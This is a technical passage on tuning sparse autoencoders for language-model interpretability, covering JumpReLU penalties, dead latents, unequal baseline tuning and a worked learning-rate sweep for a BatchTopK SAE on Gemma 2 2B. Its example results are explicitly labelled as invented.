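This penalty has a nonzero slope wherever a latent is active, so it also trains the encoder and decoder. Its gradient competes with the reconstruction gradient in both from the start, so changing λ has an immediate effect. For a unit-length decoder direction, the slope is 3.4 at an activation of 0.1 but only 0.005 at an activation of 1, so the penalty removes weak activations and hardly shrinks strong ones.

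Anthropic also added a small loss on silent latents, which it found extremely helpful against dead latents. The published formula uses the activation after the threshold, which is zero for a silent latent, so as written it gives the encoder no gradient that would make the latent fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead use the pre-activation, which fits the name "pre-act loss" and pushes silent latents towards firing.

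The third large change, the bandwidth used for the threshold gradients, may matter most, because Google DeepMind's version has since worked well with a wider one. In their SynthSAEBench experiments, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept Google DeepMind's procedure but set both the starting threshold and the bandwidth to 1, and JumpReLU trained well with few dead latents. Relative to the length of the inputs, that bandwidth is about 35 times Google DeepMind's and close to Anthropic's.

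These runs don't isolate the effect of the bandwidth, because they used a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴, compared with Google DeepMind's 7×10⁻⁵, and a controller that adjusted λ automatically, which could hide a slow response. Google DeepMind swept the bandwidth and found that 0.001 worked well across models and layers, but it trained for 8 billion tokens, which gives the noise from a narrow window more time to average out.

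Decaying the learning rate and raising λ over the whole run seem to be less important parts of Anthropic's recipe. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left out the decay and raised λ over only 100 million tokens, and training still worked. Some of the other constants may also be unnecessary.

### Unequal tuning in published comparisons

A design can look better because its inventors tuned it more carefully than its competitors. Gao and colleagues compared TopK with three alternatives on GPT-2 small, including ProLU, an earlier design much like JumpReLU. They tried the following settings for the alternatives.

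| Design | Learning rates | L1 coefficients | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5×10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 2×10⁻⁴, 4×10⁻⁴ | 5, from 0.0017 to 0.017 | 20 |
| Gated | 2.5×10⁻⁵, 5×10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ | 5, from 0.001 to 0.02 | 15 |
| ProLU | 2.5×10⁻⁵, 5×10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ | 6, from 0.0005 to 0.02 | 18 for each of two gradient estimates |

This is more tuning than most baselines get, and the training runs were long. Dead latents can't explain the results either, because the baselines had about as few as TopK, or fewer.

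Gao and colleagues may not have tried high enough learning rates for gated SAEs. Their highest was 10⁻⁴, but Google DeepMind used 3×10⁻⁴ with a batch 1/32 the size. Larger batches usually allow higher rates, although long runs favor lower ones. Gao and colleagues don't report which rate worked best. At 32,768 latents, TopK was only about as good as gated, so even a small improvement in the gated runs could have put gated ahead.

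In the ProLU grid, every run with one of the two gradient estimates had an L0 below 25, even at the smallest coefficient, so these runs can't be compared with TopK at an L0 of 128, where Gao and colleagues compared how the designs scale with width.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that their own design, JumpReLU, reconstructed at least as well as TopK, and often slightly better. They swept the bandwidth for JumpReLU, but for TopK they applied the auxiliary loss to 512 dead latents, OpenAI's value for GPT-2 small. OpenAI's rule of about half the input dimension would give about 2,000 for Gemma 2 9B. Using 512 instead probably had a small effect, since OpenAI found little sensitivity to this number, but JumpReLU's advantage was also small.

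The training recipe can matter more than the choice of design. In a single-seed comparison by Vafaii and colleagues, JumpReLU at first matched the true features worst of three ordinary designs, but it matched them best after the recipes were improved. Small differences between designs are therefore hard to trust.

No published study sweeps the learning rate separately for each design and compares the results at the same L0, so it is unknown whether any design tolerates a wider range of learning rates than the others.

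### The designs on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each design on SynthSAEBench at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds per value. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had nearly identical F1 scores at an L0 of 20 or 25, and similar reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1, peaking at about 0.88, while classifiers trained directly on the labels averaged 0.974.

The ranking of the designs changed with the data. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did poorly on every measure when the features formed deep hierarchies, but they matched the true directions better than any other design when the strength of each feature varied widely.

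The number of dead latents depended on both the design and L0. At an L0 of 15, BatchTopK had more dead latents than at higher values, and Matryoshka SAEs had many more, even though both used an auxiliary loss. These latents still fired occasionally, but far too rarely to be useful. Giving each nested dictionary its own auxiliary loss reduced the problem in Matryoshka SAEs but did not eliminate it. The L1 design avoided the problem as long as λ rose gradually at the start.

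The auxiliary loss may need little tuning at ordinary values of k and more at very low ones. The learning rate could also have contributed, because all runs used the same rate and the noise estimate behind the square-root rule implies that the best rate falls as k falls. By that estimate, a rate that suits an L0 of 45 would be about 1.7 times too high at 15.

### Methods that set k or λ automatically

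The SynthSAEBench controller adjusts λ to reach a target L0. It has five constants, which control smoothing and the speed of adjustment. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give one set of values for both L1 and JumpReLU, but the user still has to choose the target L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the target during training by changing L0 until the decoder directions were as dissimilar as possible. This worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The similarity takes many steps to respond to a change in L0 and is almost flat just above the best value, so the method can easily overshoot to a low L0, from which the SAE may not recover. The starting L0, the learning rate for L0 and the limits on each change all had a large effect.

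Other methods let the number of active latents depend on the input. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, use the length of the input vector to estimate how large the latent activations should be in total, and activate latents until they reach that total. Their SAE has no k to tune and reconstructs about as well as TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that it has an extra loss setting that may affect L0, and that its L0 tends to be much higher than most people consider practical.

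*AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to score how complex each text is, and gives complex texts more latents. The number of latents is

$$k = k_{\min}+\frac{k_{\max}-k_{\min}}{1+e^{-s(u-0.5)}},$$

where $u$ is the complexity score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One training run replaces a series of runs at different values of k, but the user now has to choose $k_{\min}$, $k_{\max}$ and the slope $s$, and to train the probe. The slope matters a lot. With $s = 1$, k covers only the middle quarter of the range between $k_{\min}$ and $k_{\max}$, while with $s = 10$ it covers nearly all of it.

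The method in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) comes closest to removing the need to choose a sparsity level. It replaces the activation function with sparsemax, which sets many outputs to exactly zero, and trains on reconstruction alone. On ImageNet, an average of 24 latents were active per image, and the paper proposes using that number as k for TopK SAEs, which takes one extra training run. But there is no particular reason to expect that training only for reconstruction will lead to the L0 that gives the most accurate features, so 24 is better treated as the middle of a sweep.

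Some recent designs add settings to tune. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) puts a sparsity penalty back into TopK and searches for λ separately for each combination of dataset, model, k and type of penalty. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each latent its own penalty weight. It searches 36 combinations of settings for this design, compared with six for TopK and five for the ordinary L1 penalty, and holds several other constants fixed. Such designs may produce better latents, but searching a larger grid for them than for the baselines also gives them more chances of a good run.

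### Which values carry over to new models

k is easier to reuse than λ in one sense, because a k of 64 gives 64 active latents on any model. The best k can still change. With only 25 latents for the 50 features in their toy data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got the cleanest latents at an L0 near 7.6 instead of 11, because a narrow dictionary has fewer features to represent. A k chosen in a cheap sweep at a small width may therefore be too low for the final dictionary.

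Anthropic's constants have transferred well so far. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the recommended learning rate, bandwidth, penalty steepness and weight for silent latents on Gemma 2 2B without retuning them. These values require Anthropic's input scaling.

OpenAI's settings for the auxiliary loss carried over less fully to a weather model. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports more success with OpenAI's TopK recipe than with an L1 penalty. But with the usual weight of 1/32 and 512 dead latents, some of the sparser SAEs never used all their latents. The runs used each data point only once, so more training might have helped, but the paper also suggests retuning the auxiliary loss for very sparse SAEs.

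## A worked sweep for a new dictionary, and how failed runs show

Suppose you want a BatchTopK SAE with 131,072 latents for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and you can train it on at most 500 million tokens. The plan below takes 20 runs and about 25 GPU-hours. Its timings come from published measurements, but all the errors and dead-latent shares are invented.

### Preparing the data and fixing k

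The sweep starts with the activation vectors of about 100,000 tokens, leaving out the first position of each text. The next step is to compute γ, the length of the mean vector relative to the spread of the data. Simon and colleagues normalize each vector before computing γ, because differences in vector length between tokens would otherwise make γ look too small.

The next step is to subtract the mean vector from the original data and multiply everything by one constant so that the average length is √2304, or 48. Subtracting the mean takes almost no time and removes the risk that the decoder offset fails to learn it. Stevens advises against worrying about the mean because the offset can learn it, which is usually true when γ is below 1. The last step is to run the untrained SAE on the sample and count the latents that never fire. If more than a few percent never fire, the data needs fixing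 before any tuning.

This example sets k before the learning rate, because the best rate may depend on k. Vafaii and colleagues scored Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 131,000 latents with single-latent probes, and accuracy rose steadily from 0.711 at an L0 of 12 to 0.781 at an L0 of 264. Their own BatchTopK dictionaries of this width did best on probing at a target L0 of 600, but used inputs rescaled to equal variance in every direction. Smaller values of k give latents that are easier to explain, so this example uses 200 as a compromise.

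The other settings stay fixed: batches of 4,096 tokens, Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, a 1,000-step warmup, linear decay over the last 20% of steps, gradient clipping at 1, and an auxiliary loss for dead latents. The weights stay in 32 bits because memory is not tight at these widths and reports on 16-bit weights conflict. According to SAELens, SAEs often train badly in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, but chanind-goodfire found 16-bit weights harmless.

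### Sweeping the learning rate at three small widths

The small runs should stop at about the same stage of training as the final one. If the number of tokens needed to converge grows as $n^{0.6}$, 500 million tokens at 131,072 latents correspond to about 220 million at 32,768, 150 million at 16,384 and 100 million at 8,192. Training every width on 500 million tokens would bring the narrow dictionaries closer to convergence and bias their best learning rates downwards.

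Five learning rates, each double the one before and centred on the common value of 3×10⁻⁴, make 15 runs. For a kind of model with no published rate to start from, it is safer to begin with a coarser sweep, such as the roughly threefold steps that Beattie and colleagues used. The table shows invented results as the percentage of variance left unexplained on held-out tokens.

| Width | 7.5×10⁻⁵ | 1.5×10⁻⁴ | 3×10⁻⁴ | 6×10⁻⁴ | 1.2×10⁻³ |
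|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 25.3 | **25.0** | 25.5 |
| 16,384 | 25.2 | 23.8 | 23.1 | **23.0** | 23.9 |
| 32,768 | 23.1 | 21.8 | **21.2** | 21.3 | 22.5 |

Every row has its lowest error inside the grid, with a worse result on either side. If 1.2×10⁻³ had given the lowest error at 8,192 latents, the next step would be a run at 2.4×10⁻³, because a best value at the top of the grid only shows that the optimum is at least that high.

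The best grid point is the same for the first two widths, so the grid alone is too coarse to show a trend. A parabola through the lowest point and its two neighbours, with the learning rate on a logarithmic axis, gives a finer estimate. If the three errors are $y_-$, $y_0$ and $y_+$, the minimum lies

$$\frac{y_- - y_+}{2\,(y_- - 2y_0 + y_+)}$$

grid steps above the middle point. For 32,768 latents, this is 0.5/1.4, or 0.36 steps, which gives 3×10⁻⁴ × 2^0.36, or 3.8×10⁻⁴. The other two widths give 5.5×10⁻⁴ and 4.5×10⁻⁴.

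### Testing the extrapolated rate at full width

In this example, the best rate falls to 0.70 of its value when the width quadruples, an exponent of about −0.26. Extrapolating the fit over another fourfold increase, to 131,072 latents, gives a rate of 2.7×10⁻⁴, while the 1/√n rule gives 1.9×10⁻⁴. The fit doesn't refute the rule. If each estimated optimum could be off by 10%, the size of the exponent could be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.40, and the extrapolation also assumes that the fit holds at the larger width.

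The rates 1.4×10⁻⁴, 2×10⁻⁴ and 2.8×10⁻⁴ are therefore worth testing at full width. Suppose the errors are 19.2%, 19.0% and 19.0%, with 1%, 2% and 7% of latents dead. The middle rate is then the best choice, because it ties for the lowest error and leaves fewer latents dead than the highest rate.

Probing scores are unlikely to distinguish runs this close. When Vafaii and colleagues retrained BatchTopK dictionaries of this width with five seeds, single-latent probing accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.002. By Chanin's formula, the scores of two single runs would have to differ by about 0.008 for the gap to be meaningful.

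The last step is to repeat the best run with two new seeds, each with its own data order. These runs show how much the error varies and which latents reappear. If the errors are 18.9% and 19.1%, the gap between 19.0% and 19.2% in the rate test is no larger than the spread between seeds, and the lowest rate is still a candidate.

### What the sweep costs

On one H100, chanind-goodfire measured 0.1787 seconds per full-precision step with 262,144 latents and batches of 4,096. Step time in that study was nearly proportional to width from 262,144 to 786,432 latents, so a step at 131,072 should take about 0.089 seconds. Narrow dictionaries are slightly less efficient. When Vafaii and colleagues cut the width eightfold, from 131,072 to 16,384, training was only 6.6 times faster.

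Running Gemma to produce the activations also takes an estimated 15 seconds per million tokens. Its layers up to this point have about a billion weights, so each token requires roughly two billion operations. The estimate assumes Gemma runs at the arithmetic speed of the measured SAE step, and a well-optimized setup could be faster.

| Stage | Runs | Tokens per run | SAE training, GPU-hours | Gemma, separate streams | Gemma, shared streams |
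|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 latents | 5 | 100M | 0.2 | 2.1 | – |
| 16,384 latents | 5 | 150M | 0.6 | 3.1 | – |
| 32,768 latents | 5 | 220M | 1.7 | 4.6 | 0.9 for all 15 runs |
| 131,072 latents, three rates | 3 | 500M | 9.1 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 131,072 latents, two new seeds | 2 | 500M | 6.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Total | 20 | 4.85B in all | about 18 | about 20 | about 7 |

If every run produces its own activations, the plan takes about 38 GPU-hours, more than half of them spent running Gemma. If all 15 small SAEs train on one shared stream of activations and the full-width SAEs at the three learning rates share another, the total falls to about 25. The small sweep drops from about 12 hours to 3.3, less than the 5.1 hours of a single full-width run. Its 15 SAEs need about 21 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer state, so they fit on one 80 GB GPU together with Gemma.

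These figures are rough, judging by published totals. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports about 17 hours on two A800 GPUs for 30 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, each trained on about 500 million tokens. That is 1.1 GPU-hours per SAE, about half the estimate above for Gemma alone, so the runs probably shared activations.

*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports that training an SAE on Qwen3-1.7B took 116 A100-hours. The SAE had about 131,000 latents, 64 times its input dimension, and was trained on an 80 GB text corpus. With the same corpus and multiple, an SAE on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 352 hours, even though its dictionary was smaller because that model has shorter activation vectors. Timing a few hundred steps on your own hardware is more reliable than any of these numbers.

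Spreading one small-batch run over many GPUs wastes most of their capacity. Vafaii and colleagues took 17.9 seconds to process a million tokens at 131,072 latents on eight H200s, while one H100 would take an estimated 22 seconds. The software differed, but giving each GPU its own run clearly uses them better.

### Shared streams or stored activations

A shared stream works when you know all the settings in advance. Stored activations also help with runs you add later. With them, testing one more learning rate at 8,192 latents takes about two minutes of SAE training, but it takes 27 minutes if Gemma has to process the 100 million tokens again. SAELens can store activations and recommends this for experiments with training settings. EleutherAI's sparsify library always recomputes them, which needs no disk space but makes repeated trials slower.

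Disk space is the main obstacle. At 16 bits per number, one Gemma vector takes 4,608 bytes, so 220 million tokens take 1 TB and 500 million take 2.3 TB. OSU NLP Group's *Package saev*, the documentation for a library for vision models, gives a similar figure of 723 GB for one layer of a small image model on 1.2 million images.

Reading speed can also become a bottleneck. A single SAE with 8,192 latents could process about 3.4 GB of stored vectors per second, faster than many disks can supply. Trained together, all 15 small SAEs need only about 0.1 GB per second, because each batch is used for 15 training steps. OSU NLP Group's library therefore loads each batch once and trains several SAEs on it. Settings that change how the data loads, such as batch size, require a separate pass, which is one more reason to leave batch size out of a first sweep.

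### An order of priority for a small budget

1. Scale and centre the data. This takes minutes, and tuning the learning rate can't reliably make up for a large offset.
2. Choose k, if possible by comparing two values in short runs. If k is too low, the SAE mixes features, and the reconstruction error can reward it for doing so.
3. Sweep five learning rates at 16,384 latents and carry the best one to full width with the 1/√n rule. Among the optimizer settings, a bad learning rate is the likeliest to ruin a run.
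4. Spend most of the remaining budget on one long run at full width. Latents keep changing long after the reconstruction error has almost settled.
5. Add a second seed if you plan to study individual latents. It won't improve the dictionary, but it shows which latents to trust.
6. Leave batch size, warmup, β₁, β₂ and ε at published values that belong together. Most reported effects are small, and a new batch size would also call for a new learning rate.

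The learning-rate sweep and the long run together take about 6.3 GPU-hours with a shared stream. If that is still too much, a narrower dictionary with enough training is better than a wide one whose training stops early.

### Symptoms, causes and checks

The table includes problems specific to designs with a sparsity penalty, since the same workflow applies to them.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
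|---|---|---|
| Dead latents rise early | Large offset in the data; learning rate too high | Count silent latents on a fixed sample before the first step. If few are silent, repeat the first 2,000 steps at half the rate |
| Loss spikes | A few very large inputs; learning rate too high; clipping limit too loose | Log the gradient norm and the longest input in each batch, and look at the tokens behind each spike |
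| L0 ignores λ | JumpReLU bandwidth too narrow; run too short | Log the thresholds at two values of λ and see whether they rise at the same speed |
| L0 is far from target | λ copied from another scaling convention; low-precision averages for JumpReLU thresholds; BatchTopK inference threshold not settled | Compare L0 in training mode and inference mode on the same tokens; for JumpReLU, repeat a short run with full-precision averages |
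| Average loss is good but first tokens have large errors | Training excluded those tokens; low-precision optimizer averages | Measure error by token position and compare with a full-precision run |
| A narrow SAE matches a wide one | Test too coarse; extra latents dead or duplicated; wide run too short or at too high a rate | Compare reconstruction error at equal L0, count live and distinct latents, and rerun the wide SAE at half the rate |

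The usual counter marks a latent as dead only after it has gone a set number of tokens without firing. If that limit is 10 million tokens and each batch has 4,096, no latent can count as dead before about step 2,440. The logged share of dead latents therefore stays at zero until then, and then jumps, even if most of them died at the very start. Counting the latents that never fire on a fixed sample of tokens avoids this delay.

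When L0 doesn't respond to λ in Google DeepMind's version of JumpReLU, the run may be too short. SAELens recommends at least 2 billion tokens for this version, four times as many as this example uses. If L0 still hasn't fallen by the end of the run, SAELens suggests a wider bandwidth and possibly a higher starting threshold.

In BatchTopK, L0 can be wrong after training because of the running average that sets the inference threshold. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* uses a momentum of 0.999 and starts tracking at step 1,000. If the average starts from zero, it reaches 63% of the true threshold after 1,000 updates and 99% after about 4,600. A short test run can therefore show far too many active latents at inference, even though training kept exactly k per token on average.

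Large errors on first tokens matter only if someone will use the SAE on those tokens. If training excluded them, as in this example, the simplest remedy is to skip them at inference too. Adding them to the training data is riskier, because their activation vectors are much longer and could dominate the squared error.

The hardest case to diagnose is a wide SAE that scores no better than a narrow one. In Vafaii and colleagues' experiments, BatchTopK's single-latent probing accuracy rose only from 0.767 at 16,384 latents to 0.773 at 131,072 and then levelled off, while BeFOND's kept rising up to 524,288. The benchmark can therefore detect gains from width, so BatchTopK's flat scores don't show that a wider dictionary had no more features to learn. A lower learning rate and a longer run are worth trying before settling for the narrow dictionary.
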